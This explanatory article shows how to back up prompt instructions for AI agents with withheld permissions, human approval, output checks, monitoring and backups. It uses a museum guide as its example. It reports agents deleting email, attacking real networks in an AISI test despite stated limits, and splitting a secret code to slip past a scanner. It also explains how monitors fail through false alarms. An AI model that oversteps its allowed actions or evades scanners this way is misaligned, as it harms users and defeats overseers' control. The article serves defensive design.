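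The most direct safeguard is to withhold a permission. If Yue's agent had been able to read her email but not change it, its attempts to delete messages would have failed even after the rule disappeared. After the cryptocurrency case, OpenAI likewise planned to block live internet access in similar tasks. A security engineer quoted by SecurityBrief UK recommends blocking such access for all agents by default and granting it only when a task needs it.

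In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), written instructions alone failed to keep some AI agents from acting against real targets. The agents had to break into simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI had also given the agents live internet access, so they could reach real targets without escaping from a sandbox. Willison points out that AISI had switched off the models' own cyber safeguards for the test, so ordinary products may behave differently.

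With human approval, the software holds a request until a person accepts it, whereas writing "ask me first" in the prompt leaves the model to decide whether to ask. Approval is useful only if the person understands the request and can see its likely consequences. OpenAI describes an agent that got past a scanner by splitting a secret access code into two pieces and putting them together later. Each step could look acceptable to someone approving them one at a time.

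To catch such sequences, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but didn't publish the counts. Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI thinks active monitoring would have revealed its own incident sooner.

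False alarms limit how well monitoring works. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 break the rules. A monitor catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. Only 9 of its 109 alerts are real, so a person reviewing them may start dismissing alerts without reading them. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since been trying to reduce needless interruptions.

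An output check examines the guide's answer before a child sees it. A simple program can count sentences reliably, but a list of forbidden phrases would miss "Where do you live? Let's find it on the map!" A model judge could recognise that as a request for an address, but it also relies on a written instruction and can make mistakes.

Combining an imperfect instruction with an imperfect check can help a lot. If the guide asks for an address in one conversation in 1,000, and the check misses one such question in ten, the question would reach a child in about one conversation in 10,000. This assumes the two failures are independent. The real rate will be higher if the guide usually phrases the question in the friendly, indirect way that the check tends to miss.

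### Who has to build them

The designer can write the rule about addresses herself, but she needs other people to put most of the stronger safeguards in place.

| Safeguard | Use in the museum | Who sets it up | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld permission | The guide can't send messages or open visitor records | Engineers, or the designer if the product lets her choose the tools | Someone connects a new tool, or the software has a flaw |
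| Human approval | Staff approve any change the guide suggests to the object list | Engineers build the step; the museum provides the staff | Staff approve without reading |
| Output check | Software blocks requests for personal details | Engineers, with examples from the teacher | The question takes an unexpected form |
| Monitoring and a stop control | Staff can switch off every tablet at once | Engineers and the staff on duty | False alarms, or nobody is watching |
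| Backup | The museum keeps a separate copy of the object list | The curator or the museum's IT staff | It restores data but can't undo harm to a child |

People without programming skills can arrange some safeguards other than written instructions, such as backups. When William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude only to update page numbers, it accidentally deleted a year of his lecture notes, but a copy on the file-storage service Dropbox saved them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A rule against deleting files might not have helped, since Claude described the deletion as an accident.

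The designer can also write down, in plain language, what must never happen and ask the engineers what will prevent it if the model doesn't follow the prompt. For the rule about addresses, the answer might be an output check and software that doesn't store conversations. For a lost child, it might be a large red button on the tablet that calls staff without involving the model.
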